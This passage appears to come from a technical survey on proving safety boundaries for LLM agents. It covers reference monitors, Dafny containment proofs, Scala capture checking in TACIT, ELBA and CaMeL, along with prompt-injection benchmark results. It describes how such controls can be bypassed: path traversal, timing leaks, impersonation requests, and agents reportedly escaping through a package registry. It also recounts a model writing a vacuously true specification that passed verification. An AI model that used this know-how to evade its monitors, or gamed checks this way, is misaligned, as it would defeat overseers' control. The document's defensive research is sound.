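Robust safety suits a learned component better than ordinary type soundness, which covers only the programs that the checker accepts. Robust safety covers anything that could be linked to the trusted code, so a learned component can take the attacker's place in the theorem. As with the payment gate, the proof does not depend on how that component behaves.

The attacker must be well typed. A model that only sends text to a gate satisfies the purpose of this condition, because text is data and cannot serve as a reference. A model whose code runs alongside the gate needs a further check, such as a type system that tracks capabilities, as Scala's can. Patrignani and Blackshear also cite sandboxing work by Sammler and colleagues, where the untrusted code can be untyped and the invariant is a policy on system calls.

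### Two harmless agents with a harmful combination

Suppose one agent can add companies to the list of approved payees, and another can request payments to any approved payee. Neither agent alone can pay an unlisted company, but together they can, because the first can add it to the list. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026, preprint) formalizes such cases. Spera uses "capability" to mean anything an agent can do, such as searching for flights, rather than an unforgeable reference.

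In his model, a rule (S, T) means that an agent with all the abilities in S can obtain those in T. The closure cl(A) of a set of abilities A is everything obtainable from A by applying the rules repeatedly. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden. The counterexample needs three abilities and one rule:

{u₁, u₂} → {f}, where f is forbidden

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

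The two agents are unsafe together, although each is safe alone. This could not happen if every rule had a single precondition, because anything obtainable from the combined set would be obtainable from one of its members.

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this phenomenon for decades as privilege escalation. He claims credit for the formal treatment of AI agents. He works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods in the preprint, according to its first page.

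Spera examined 900 recorded or specified sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks to find out how common rules with several preconditions are. He reports at least one such rule in 383 of them, or 42.6 per cent (47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench). An automated procedure identified the rules. Two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand, and they agreed well on the ToolBench part (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). One team processed both datasets, and results from two further benchmarks are pending.

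The 42.6 per cent includes harmless joint dependencies, so it is not a rate of dangerous combinations. In Spera's illustration, for example, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The figure supports only the claim that a model of agents needs to represent joint dependencies.

The preprint also contains a false theorem. It states that new abilities bring diminishing returns, meaning that an ability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the counterexample above, adding u₂ to an empty set yields one ability, but adding it to {u₁} yields two, u₂ and f. The error undermines the guarantees Spera derives from this theorem, though the result about unsafe pairs doesn't depend on it.

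A robustly safe component keeps its invariant whatever other code it runs with, so two robustly safe Move modules each keep their own invariants when they run together. Spera's conclusion that checking components one by one can never guarantee the safety of the whole is therefore too broad. The two payment agents fail because "cannot pay a stranger" was established for each agent alone, and no gate enforces it for both.

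The remedy is to compute the closure of the agents' combined abilities before they start working together. One algorithm gives each rule a counter of missing preconditions. Whenever an ability becomes available, the algorithm lowers the counter of every rule that needs it, and when a counter reaches zero, it adds that rule's results. Its running time grows linearly with the total size of the rules. For the payment agents, both abilities are present, so the counter falls from two to zero and the algorithm adds the forbidden payment to the closure. The designer can then withhold one of the abilities or require the owner's approval for changes to the payee list. Adding an agent or a tool requires repeating the computation.

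Introducing one object to another also has two preconditions, because the sender must hold a reference to each. If two programs with separate reference graphs later share even one object, the earlier proof that they cannot affect each other no longer applies, and the designer has to analyse the combined graph.

The closure will miss any dangerous combination that nobody wrote a rule for. It also treats abilities as permanent and ignores quantities, so showing that Sterling's two agents can overspend their shared budget requires an invariant on the amounts.

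## Proving a boundary safe for every action a model could choose

Security researchers described this kind of gate long before anyone wanted to put a language model behind one. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be running programs they had written themselves. Anderson (1972) reported the conclusions of a panel that studied the problem in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The panel assumed that any user might be malicious and proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

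A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

1. **It is tamper-proof.** A program that can alter the monitor can switch off its checks.
2. **It is always invoked.** This is complete mediation. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism, and the other requirements apply to them too.
3. **It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

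Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own area of memory. But to use a file or a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not meet the requirements, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. Teams had also broken into it several times.

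Anderson thought a failed break-in would have shown little, since the result depends heavily on the team's skill. A proof is better evidence, but a proof about the monitor's logic addresses only the third requirement. The first two depend on how engineers install the monitor and what else they connect to the system.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and stops it just before a violation. Such a monitor sees only the current run up to the present step, which has three consequences:

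- It has to judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If the run so far violates the policy, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step would put things right. The program might end before it reaches that step.
- If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps.

Because of these limits, monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. For example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop.

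The first consequence also excludes rules about the flow of information. Whether a secret influenced a message depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and that is a fact about another run. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule in its place. Schneider's example is "send no messages after reading a file", which needs a monitor with two states:

| State | The program reads a file | The program sends a message |
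|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and change to "file read" | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the program |

This rule keeps the contents of files out of messages, but it also blocks messages unrelated to any file. It works only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these ways may be hidden deep in the system.

Such a monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment. But the monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, since time keeps passing.

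### Monitors that hold back or insert actions

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors, which they called edit automata, that can suppress or insert actions as well as stop a program. They counted a policy as enforced only if the monitor's output always obeys it (soundness) and a run that already obeys it keeps its meaning (transparency). Without transparency, a monitor that suppressed every action would often meet the definition.

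In one of their examples, customers at a market have to pay for the apples they take, before or after taking them. A monitor that can only stop the program has no good response to a customer who takes apples first. Allowing the action risks a theft, and stopping the program may block an honest purchase. An edit automaton holds back the "take" action until the customer pays, and then releases both actions together. If the customer does something else first, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the purchase.

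*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), by the same researchers, extended the theory to programs that never end. The monitor holds actions back and releases them whenever the run so far obeys the policy. This works for renewal properties, where an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are valid, so the monitor eventually releases every action in a valid run. The policy must also be computable for finite runs and allow a program to do nothing. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything eventually writes an audit record".

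An edit automaton could have prevented the half-booked trip, in which the assistant had 100 to spend on two flights at 60 each. It would hold the first payment until the second arrived, then drop both because their total exceeded the balance.

This only works if the assistant can continue without a real response to the first payment. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor can't pretend to send a message and then wait for the reply. If the assistant needs the airline's confirmation before it can choose a return flight, the gate has to let the first payment through or refuse it. In their earlier report, Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce only safety properties, as in Schneider's result, when the monitor has to let each valid action through before it sees the next and the program may attempt any actions in any order. Most agents choose each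 step after seeing the result of the last, so safety properties are the realistic target for a gate.

### A procedure with no body

These results establish which policies a monitor can enforce, but they don't prove that a particular piece of code enforces one. Moon and Varshney's containment verification provides such a proof for an agentic framework, the software that carries out the actions a model requests.

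A procedure with no body represents the model in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its declaration gives only the type of its result, `Action`, which lists everything the framework lets a model request. Since there is no code to analyse, the verifier must assume the procedure could return any value of that type, so the proof must hold for all of them. Verification researchers call this treatment of an unknown value havoc.

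Havoc covers strategic behaviour as well as random behaviour. A model might remember everything that has happened, plan many steps ahead and adapt to each result. Whatever its strategy, it produces some sequence of actions, and the proof covers every sequence. If the model's choices involve chance, each outcome of the random draws gives one such sequence.

*PerMIT* (2026), which describes a way to protect an agent's stored memory from attackers, uses the same idea in Lean. It represents the protected language model as an arbitrary function and proves theorems for every such function, every attacker and runs of any length. The theorems still have conditions on the system's deployment, input and starting state.

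### The soundness theorem

Moon and Varshney describe a framework as a labelled transition system, in which the model's actions serve as the external signals and each step also produces a boundary event. A boundary event is an effect on the outside world, such as sending a payment. The notation

s —a/e→ s′

means that in state s, action a can produce event e and lead to state s′. Every action has at least one possible step in every state. If the framework rejects an action, the event is "no effect", so the system can always continue.

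A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true or false for each step. It can depend on the state before the step (s), the action (a), the event (e) and the state afterwards (s′), so it can forbid an effect directly. An ordinary invariant is the special case that ignores the action and the event.

The proof uses two such systems with the same set of actions. The abstract one is a specification of safe behaviour, and the concrete one models how the framework's code operates. Let m stand for abstract states and c for concrete ones, with policies Πᴹ and Πᶜ. The concrete system refines the abstract one if there is a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events that satisfy three conditions:

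- **Start:** The initial states are related: (m₀, c₀) ∈ R.
- **Step:** If (m, c) ∈ R and c —a/f→ c′, then there are e and m′ such that m —a/e→ m′, (m′, c′) ∈ R and (e, f) ∈ Q.
- **Safety:** For every such pair of matching steps, Πᴹ(m, a, e, m′) ⇒ Πᶜ(c, a, f, c′).

By the soundness theorem, if every step of the abstract system satisfies Πᴹ for every sequence of actions, and the concrete system refines the abstract one, then every step of the concrete system satisfies Πᶜ, whatever the model does.

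Suppose a simplified payment gate controls an account that starts with 100, and the bank pays every admitted request at once. The abstract system stores only the number r, the money left. The concrete system stores a list of the payments it has sent. The relation R holds when r equals 100 minus the total of the list, and Q pairs "pay x" with "send x" and "no effect" with "no effect". Both systems accept a request only if the amount is positive and no more than the money left. Πᴹ requires r to be at least 0 after each step, and Πᶜ requires the payments on the list to total at most 100.

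| Action from the model | Concrete event | List of payments | Abstract event | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | empty | | 100 |
| Pay 60 | Send 60 | 60 | Pay 60 | 40 |
| Pay 60 | No effect | 60 | No effect | 40 |
| Pay 30 | Send 30 | 60, 30 | Pay 30 | 10 |

The proof of the theorem is by induction on the number of steps. The initial states are related because 100 minus the total of an empty list is 100. Suppose the two systems are in related states and the concrete system takes a step on whatever action the model returns. By the second condition, the abstract system can take a matching step on the same action, and the new states are again related.

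Repeating this builds an abstract run alongside the concrete one, with the same actions. The abstract system is safe for every sequence of actions, so each of its steps satisfies Πᴹ. The third condition then implies that the matching concrete step satisfies Πᶜ. In the example, if r is at least 0 and r equals 100 minus the total, the total is at most 100.

R therefore has the same role as the inductive invariant in the first payment proof. The theorem is short, and most of the work is finding R for a real framework and proving the second condition for each kind of step.

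### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. An agent in PocketFlow is a graph whose nodes each do one piece of work and then return an action. The framework follows the edge labelled with that action to the next node. The action type in the proof has four variants, and the policy gives three invariants:

- Every recorded file path starts with the path of the agent's workspace folder.
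- Every recorded tool call is on an approved list.
- The number of steps never exceeds a fixed limit.

The induction in the proof also needed some auxiliary facts, for example that the length of the recorded history matches the step counter.

An automated pipeline with seven phases used two of Anthropic's Claude models to read an agent's source code and write the specification and proofs in Dafny. When Dafny rejected a proof, the pipeline tried to repair it. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. Moon and Varshney tested the Python program with both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

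They ran the pipeline four times, twice on an agent that reads files and twice on one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, so checking the proofs took far less computation than producing them.

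Moon and Varshney believe this is the first deductive verification of an agentic framework, though it is a small case. They leave frameworks such as LangChain to future work. Larger frameworks may have dozens of action variants, each of which adds cases to the proof.

### A specification that was true of an empty list

Dafny checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the proved statement is the one people wanted. This is a particular worry when a language model writes the statement, because a model that can see the code may write a property that only describes what the code already does. Moon and Varshney therefore put an information barrier in the pipeline. The step that writes the safety property receives a template and a description of the interface, but not the code.

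The pipeline also tests each specification in three ways before the final verification:

1. The Dafny files must parse and pass the type checker.
2. When the pipeline removes most of the invariant and empties the proofs, verification must fail.
3. When a language model plants a plausible mistake in the proof file, verification must fail.

Moon and Varshney ran each agent once with the barrier and once without it. The two specifications were nearly the same for the file-reading agent, but the result for the document agent was more surprising.

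That agent may read only documents on an approved list, and its code records what it has read in a field called `docs_read`. The template had no such field. The closest match was `tool_calls`, with a list of approved tools called `allowed_tools`. With the barrier in place, the language model treated reading a document as a tool call and added each document to `tool_calls`. The template's property

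for every i, tool_calls[i] ∈ allowed_tools

then meant that the agent had read only approved documents.

Without the barrier, the language model could detect that `docs_read` had no counterpart in the template, so it left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step. The list stayed empty, which made any statement about all its entries vacuously true. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three tests without restricting which documents the agent could read.

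The tests missed the problem because none of them checked whether each safety property ever applied to anything. Removing the invariant or planting a mistake did make verification fail, but only because other parts of the proof depended on them. Moon and Varshney propose an extra test to confirm that every list in a safety property is non-empty in some reachable state. This test would have caught the failure, but it would not catch a specification that recorded only some of the documents.

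The faulty specification came from the run without the barrier, so the recommended pipeline did not produce it. But even with the barrier, the result depended on the language model choosing a sensible substitute for the missing field. Dafny doesn't check that choice, so someone still has to compare the specification with the agent. Writing policies by hand is risky too, and *Tether* describes realistic ones as tedious and error-prone to write.

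### What Dafny proves and what people have to trust

Dafny proves that the abstract system obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and that the concrete system refines it. The guarantee for a deployed agent also depends on a trusted base:

| Trusted part | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The concrete policy Πᶜ | It leaves out something that matters to the user |
| The relations R and Q | They match a state or event with the wrong counterpart |
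| Complete mediation, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity | The agent has another way to affect the outside world |
| The code that turns the model's output into a value of type `Action` | It passes on something outside the type |
| Dafny's verifier and compiler | They accept a false proof or translate the program incorrectly |

The model, its training and its prompts are not on the list. Even so, the theorem is about the concrete system, not the running Python program, and it does not cover concurrency, timing or hardware faults, among other things. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage from faults below the boundary. Sandboxes have flaws too, and Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026.

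Two of Anderson's requirements, that the monitor is always invoked and that nobody can tamper with it, remain assumptions here. *Agenra* (2026) shows how they can fail even when the monitor's core is proved correct. It describes a reference monitor for agents' tool calls that uses a compiled Lean program with proofs to make its decisions. The agent may request calls but may not change the policy. This separation relies on the identity of Python objects within a single process, which, as the paper acknowledges, does not isolate arbitrary Python code. The separation holds if the agent only requests tool calls, but it may fail if the agent can run its own Python in that process.

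The monitor can also make a wrong decision when the data it relies on is wrong. For example, if the policy requires looking up a recipient's address in a directory, and an attacker has changed the directory, the monitor applies the policy correctly but approves the wrong address.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because it rests on ordinary code. This is true of the theorem, which covers every action that any model could return. But the theorem also relies on assumptions, and a more capable model is more likely to break them by finding a route that the designers missed, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped through the package registry.

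### Reading a file and running a shell command

How much the theorem guarantees depends on what the action type contains. The same theorem can apply to a framework that lets a model read a file under a given folder and to one that lets it run any shell command, meaning any instruction a user could type to the operating system.

| Action the model can request | What the gate can check | What the proof leaves open |
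|---|---|---|
| Read a file under this folder | The file's path | Whether the test on the path is the right one |
| Call an approved tool | Whether the tool is on the list | What the tool does |
| Run any shell command | The text of the command | Nearly everything the command does |

For file reading, the gate can compare the path with the workspace folder before the file is read. The PocketFlow invariant tests whether the path starts with the folder's path. If the folder is `/work`, `/work/../payroll` passes the test, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so the path leads out of the folder. `/workers/salaries` also passes, although it is in a different folder. Unless other code resolves the path first and compares whole folder names, a correct proof of this invariant will not keep the agent inside its workspace.

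A shell command is much harder to check. The gate can read the text `python report.py`, but the effect depends on what is in `report.py`, which the agent may have written a minute earlier. The program could read a file, delete a folder or send an email. A policy that permits every command is easy to enforce and prove but guarantees nothing useful. A policy that permits only certain commands helps if each has limited effects. Otherwise the protection has to come from the sandbox the shell runs in.

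The approved list of tools can hide the same problem. PocketFlow's invariant requires only that each call uses a tool on the list, so if someone adds a shell to the list, the proof remains valid but guarantees far less.

For this reason, Moon and Varshney expect designers to put their effort into narrow interfaces. The drawback is that the agent can do less. An agent that writes software, for example, needs to run the programs it writes, and a fixed list of actions can't describe in advance what those programs will do.

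## Agents that must act through type-checked programs

A designer can limit what an agent's programs do by making the model write them in a language whose type checker tracks effects on the outside world. The model submits each program to the checker, and only accepted programs run.

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe TACIT, a server they built to run short Scala programs for any agent that connects to it. The Scala compiler checks each program, and accepted programs can access files, commands and the network only through a library.

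The design is meant to prevent a leak that an ordinary sandbox misses. Suppose an agent may read a private file and send text to the cloud service that hosts its model. Both actions are legitimate, so a sandbox has to allow them, but together they let the agent send the file's contents to the service. To prevent this, the checker has to track what the program does with the contents after reading them.

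### Capture sets

Under the object-capability model, code can use a file only if it holds a capability, which is a reference to that file. Scala's experimental capture checker records these capabilities in types. A value's capture set lists every capability that the value may retain.

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | A function that takes text, returns nothing useful and retains no capability |
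| `String ->{f} Unit` | The same, except that the function may use the file `f` |
| `String => Unit` | The same, except that the function may use any capability |

A function with an empty capture set is pure, meaning it can compute a result but cannot write a file, send a message or print anything. The compiler works out the set from the function's code, and it rejects a function that writes to `f` wherever the program requires a pure one. The set may include more than the function uses on a particular run, because a function that writes to `f` only under certain conditions still has `f` in its set, but it must never leave out anything the function could use.

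Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2025), in *What's in the Box*, developed the theory behind the current checker. In one of their examples, a logger writes to a file `f` and to the console. Code that holds the logger can do no more than code that holds both, so the sets are ordered:

{} <: {logger} <: {f, console}

A value with a smaller capture set can replace one with a larger set, but not the reverse. A list of printing functions counts as pure because storing a function does not run it. When code takes a function out of the list to call it, the console reappears in that code's capture set.

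Xu and colleagues proved in Lean that their core calculus is type sound and scope safe. Scope safety roughly means that a capability cannot escape the part of the program it was meant for. They also converted Scala's standard collections library, about 30,000 lines, and had to change less than 5 per cent of it.

### A wrapper for secrets

When a program reads a file from a folder the user has marked as classified, TACIT returns the text in a wrapper of type `Classified[String]`. The agent's code cannot take the text out. It can only call `map`, which accepts only a pure function, applies it to the text, and wraps the result.

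The first call to `map` below is a shortened version of one that an agent wrote during the tests. The second follows an example in the library's documentation.

```
val key = readClassified("/secrets/github.txt")
key.map(k => println(k))           // rejected
key.map(k => k.trim.toUpperCase)   // accepted
```

Printing requires an input/output capability, here called `io`, and the compiler traces it as follows.

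| | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities the function uses | `io` | None |
| Type the compiler infers | `String ->{io} Unit` | `String -> String` |
| Type `map` requires | `String -> Unit` | `String -> String` |
| Comparison of capture sets | {io} is not contained in {} | {} is contained in {} |
| Outcome | Compile error | A new `Classified[String]` |

The compiler checks a program before any of it runs, so a program containing the first call never reads the file. The agent receives the error message and can try again. The second call produces the key in capital letters, still wrapped in `Classified`. If the agent prints this value, its model receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel.

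Useful work often requires more than simple operations on wrapped text, such as capitalizing it. The agent's code can pass wrapped text to a second, trusted model, which returns a wrapped answer. This lets an agent compare confidential contracts and save a summary of the changes without revealing the contracts' text to the cloud model that wrote the program. The type system ensures that the second model receives no capabilities, but the system's operator must ensure that this model doesn't retain information from one request and reveal it in the next.

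### File access that ends with its block

To open ordinary files, a program calls `requestFileSystem` with the name of a folder and a block of code. The library creates a capability for that folder, passes it to the block and invalidates it when the block ends.

An agent might try to keep its access to a file by returning a function that reads the file later. That function's capture set contains the file capability. The capability exists only inside the block, so the type of the block's result can't mention it, and the compiler rejects the program. One agent in the tests tried to return a list of open files, which failed for the same reason. An agent also can't open a file inside `map` and copy a secret into it, because `requestFileSystem` needs the input/output capability, which the pure function passed to `map` doesn't have.

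Some checks happen at runtime. A file path is ordinary text that the program may compute while running, so the library compares it with the permitted folder when the program requests the file. For commands and network hosts, the program must request access to a list of names, and the library restricts it to that list.

### Safe mode and the missing proof

Some features of full Scala can make the compiler lose track of a capability. For example, a programmer could use an unchecked cast to relabel `String ->{f} Unit` as `String -> Unit`. TACIT compiles agents' code in safe mode, which forbids unchecked casts, runtime reflection and annotations that switch off checks. Safe mode also makes the compiler track null in types, which addresses the loophole that Amin and Tate used to break Scala's type system.

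Exceptions are harder to forbid, since dividing by zero or running out of memory can cause one, so safe mode allows them. But an exception can leak information, because its error message may contain the text that caused it. Agents' functions therefore have to return failures as ordinary values, which the library can wrap like any other secret.

A library author can mark a module as safe even though it uses forbidden features, but must then verify it by other means, as with unsafe blocks in Rust. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs a semantic soundness proof like the one *RustBelt* gave for Rust. The proof for the core calculus does not cover all of safe mode, so the trusted base includes the compiler, the library, the runtime and the second model. Xu and colleagues report several soundness errors in earlier attempts to track capabilities inside containers, which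 is a reason to want the missing proof.

### Tests of TACIT

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a folder of secrets such as passwords and API keys. They combined each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read. Another 11 tasks were open requests for secrets or messages written as if from someone with authority, such as a system administrator. Each model went through all 131 trials in classified mode, where the library wrapped the secrets, and again in unclassified mode, where they were plain text.

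| Model | Mode | Trials without a leak | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Classified | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Unclassified | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Classified | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Unclassified | 91.6% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Direct requests and impersonation caused 8 of MiniMax's 11 leaks. Prompt injections succeeded in only 3 of 120 attempts.

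Even if the trials were independent, zero leaks in 131 would rule out only leak rates above about 2.3 per cent. The trials mainly test whether the compiler and library implement the type rules correctly. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's higher completion rate with the wrapper could be an artefact of their set-up. Without the wrapper, Sonnet tended to exceed its time limit or stop to warn the user about an injection.

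They also measured whether writing Scala makes agents perform worse. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, each of three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax resolved 41.7 per cent with TACIT and 43.3 per cent without it, a difference of five issues that could easily be chance. Between 0.3 and 7.9 per cent of the programs on τ²-bench needed another attempt after a compile error, and one or two more attempts were usually enough.

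Another comparison used AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in banking, office work, Slack and travel. In 963 attack trials for each of two models, the benchmark counted one success. In that trial, the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews of the hotel the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack.

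It was less clear how much TACIT reduced task completion. Odersky and colleagues describe its results as comparable to those of CaMeL, an earlier defence. That is fair for some combinations of model and tasks, but with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9 per cent of the office tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4 per cent.

TACIT's guarantee has three explicit exclusions:

- **Wrong answers.** A program that leaks nothing may still summarize the wrong contract.
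- **Timing and termination.** A function inside `map` could run for longer if the first letter of a password is "a", and the agent could measure the delay. Repeating the trick would reveal more of the password.
- **External commands.** Scala's types do not apply to other programs that the agent's code starts, so Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox.

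### Noninterference

The property behind the wrapper is noninterference, which means that secret inputs make no difference to public outputs. Let a program P take a secret input h and a public input l, and write P(h, l) ⇓ o if P finishes with public output o. The usual version of the property is:

for all h₁, h₂ and l, if P(h₁, l) ⇓ o₁ and P(h₂, l) ⇓ o₂, then o₁ = o₂

This version is termination-insensitive because it compares only runs that finish. Consider a program that prints "done" if a secret bit is 0 and runs forever if it is 1. Every run that finishes prints "done", so the program satisfies the definition. But someone who waits a long time without seeing the message can guess that the bit is 1. The termination-sensitive version also requires that P(h₁, l) finishes if and only if P(h₂, l) does, and this program fails that requirement.

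The leak can exceed one bit if the program produces output as it runs. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on, then hangs when it reaches a secret number, reveals the whole number. A definition that compares only finished runs doesn't rule this out, since no run finishes.

The same definition covers prompt injection if h is untrusted and o must be trustworthy. For example, the text of a web page should not affect whom the agent pays.

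A type checker examines the code for every run at once, so it can establish a property that compares runs, whereas Schneider's monitors observe only the current run. If only a pure function inside `map` accesses a secret, the agent receives `Classified(****)` whatever the secret is. Odersky and colleagues conclude that purity guarantees noninterference. Because they exclude timing and termination, the guarantee can only be termination-insensitive. It also depends on the unproved parts of safe mode.

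### Guarantees inherited from the host language

In TACIT, only the programs that the agent submits have to pass the checker. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) extends the check to the whole application. In its system, ELBA, the developer writes the surrounding code in Haskell and calls the model through an ordinary function named `agent`. The call has a type t, and the Haskell program that the model returns runs only if it has type t.

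The running example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may save only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer defines a type, `Trusted Bib`, and only the function that fetches from DBLP can create values of that type. The function that saves entries accepts only those values. The agent's program must have the type `BibIO ()`, which permits searching, fetching and saving but no other effects. Between those steps the agent can sort and filter entries, but it can't save an entry it invented or write to the file directly.

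In a test on 100 topics, none of ELBA's 925 citations were incorrect, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The types prevented the model from writing the citation entries itself, but did not make it better at citing.

A program may contain further calls to `agent`, so the model can look at one result before deciding what to do next. Haskell infers the type of the inner call from its position, so an agent called inside a `BibIO` program is also limited to `BibIO`. The outer agent can restrict the inner agent further but cannot give it more power.

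Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. The argument has three steps:

1. Replace each call to `agent` with ordinary code that asks the model for a program, checks its type and runs it if it passes. If it fails, the code returns a value meaning "no result".
2. The model's program may contain further agent calls, so replace those as well. Each call has a limit on how deeply further calls can nest, and the limit falls by one at each level, so the replacement ends.
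3. The resulting program has the same type as the original and makes the same tool calls, but it contains no special agent operation. The guarantee for ordinary programs therefore applies to it.

The theorem treats the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs, so it holds even if the model is hostile. Its guarantee depends on the type the developer chose. An agent of type `Int` can only compute a number, but the theorem allows an agent of type `IO ()`, Haskell's general type for effects, to delete every file the process can reach.

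Types can also force a program to use an interface that checks data at runtime. LIO, a Haskell library, labels data with its sources and who may see it. When a program reads a web page, LIO lowers the program's trust level to that of the page. If the program then tries to send a message that only trusted data may influence, LIO stops it with an error, so a well-typed program can still fail at runtime.

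Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on the Slack part of AgentDojo, using four recent models. Every model resisted all the standard attacks even with the policies switched off, so these attacks no longer distinguished the defences. They then simulated the worst case. Whenever an inner agent read an attacker's text, they replaced the agent's prompt with that text.

| ELBA, four models, 735 trials each | Attacks resisted | Tasks completed |
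|---|---|---|
| Without policies | 425 to 621 | 494 to 558 |
| With policies | 735 | 294 to 351 |

The figure of 735 includes a correction for 29 of the 2,940 runs. AgentDojo had counted these as successful attacks because the agent opened a particular web address, but Zhou and colleagues checked them by hand and found no violation.

The policies stopped every attack but also blocked much legitimate work. When there was no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with policies and 14 to 18 without them. CaMeL completed 4 to 6 with policies, though it ran about three times as fast as ELBA.

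### Checking data as it moves, and plans before they start

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. One writes a complete program from the user's request before seeing any outside data. The other processes that data but cannot call tools. As Odersky and colleagues describe it, CaMeL's interpreter runs the program in a restricted form of Python and tracks the origin of each value. Instructions hidden in an email cannot change the program, because it is complete before either model reads the email. For the same reason, the agent cannot revise the program in response to the email, which helps explain why CaMeL completed fewer tasks than ELBA.

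Microsoft's FIDES applies information-flow policies to tool calls, covering confidentiality and trustworthiness. The ELBA paper argues that developers should reuse a mature library such as LIO for this instead of trusting a new implementation in each agent system.

In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer proposes proving more about a plan before it runs. The developer gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition, and a verifier checks the plan against them much as Dafny checks a program. This would prevent the half-booked trip. Suppose the payment tool's precondition is that the amount is no larger than the balance, and its postcondition is that the balance falls by that amount. If a plan makes two payments of 60 from an account holding 100, the verifier calculates that 40 remains after the first. The second payment's precondition fails, so the verifier rejects the plan before any money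 moves.

TACIT and ELBA also check a program before it runs, but with ordinary number types they would accept both payments, because 60 is a number in both cases. Preconditions can express the difference, but they take more work for the developer. Odersky and colleagues object that precise specifications are often unavailable, and they see types as a lighter compromise. The plan also has to be complete in advance, but an agent that doesn't know the fares yet can still write one that pays for both flights only if their total is within the balance. The verifier can prove this plan safe for every pair of fares.

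| System | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The origin of the data that tools receive | While the program runs |
| FIDES | Whether tool calls obey information-flow policies | When the agent calls a tool |
| TACIT | The capabilities that code can retain | Before each program runs, with runtime checks on paths and hosts |
| ELBA with LIO | The type of the program, then the labels on its data | Before each program runs, then while it runs |
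| Meijer's proposal | The conditions before and after each step | Before the plan runs |

The theorems also cover different properties. The machine-checked proof behind TACIT is about capabilities in Scala's core calculus. ELBA's theorem transfers guarantees from the host language, so its value for secrecy depends on the separate proofs for LIO. The LLMbda calculus (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a small language with operations for calling models, addresses information flow directly. Zhou and colleagues report that it has a formal proof of noninterference, but a developer who wants to rely on that proof has to show that the real system behaves like the calculus.

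All of these systems check a program after the model has finished it. Type-constrained decoding, which Mündler and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the type rules while the model is writing. The model generates one token at a time, and the decoder blocks any token that no well-typed program could contain at that point. To do this, the decoder has to work out which types an unfinished expression could still have. Where the program needs a number, for example, the decoder must still allow a quotation mark, because the model could go on to write `"abc".length`, which is the number 3.

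The technique avoids failed attempts but does not strengthen the guarantee, because a final check would reject the same ill-typed programs. It also requires control over how the model chooses tokens, which customers of a cloud service may not have.

### What a theorem called "type safety" delivers

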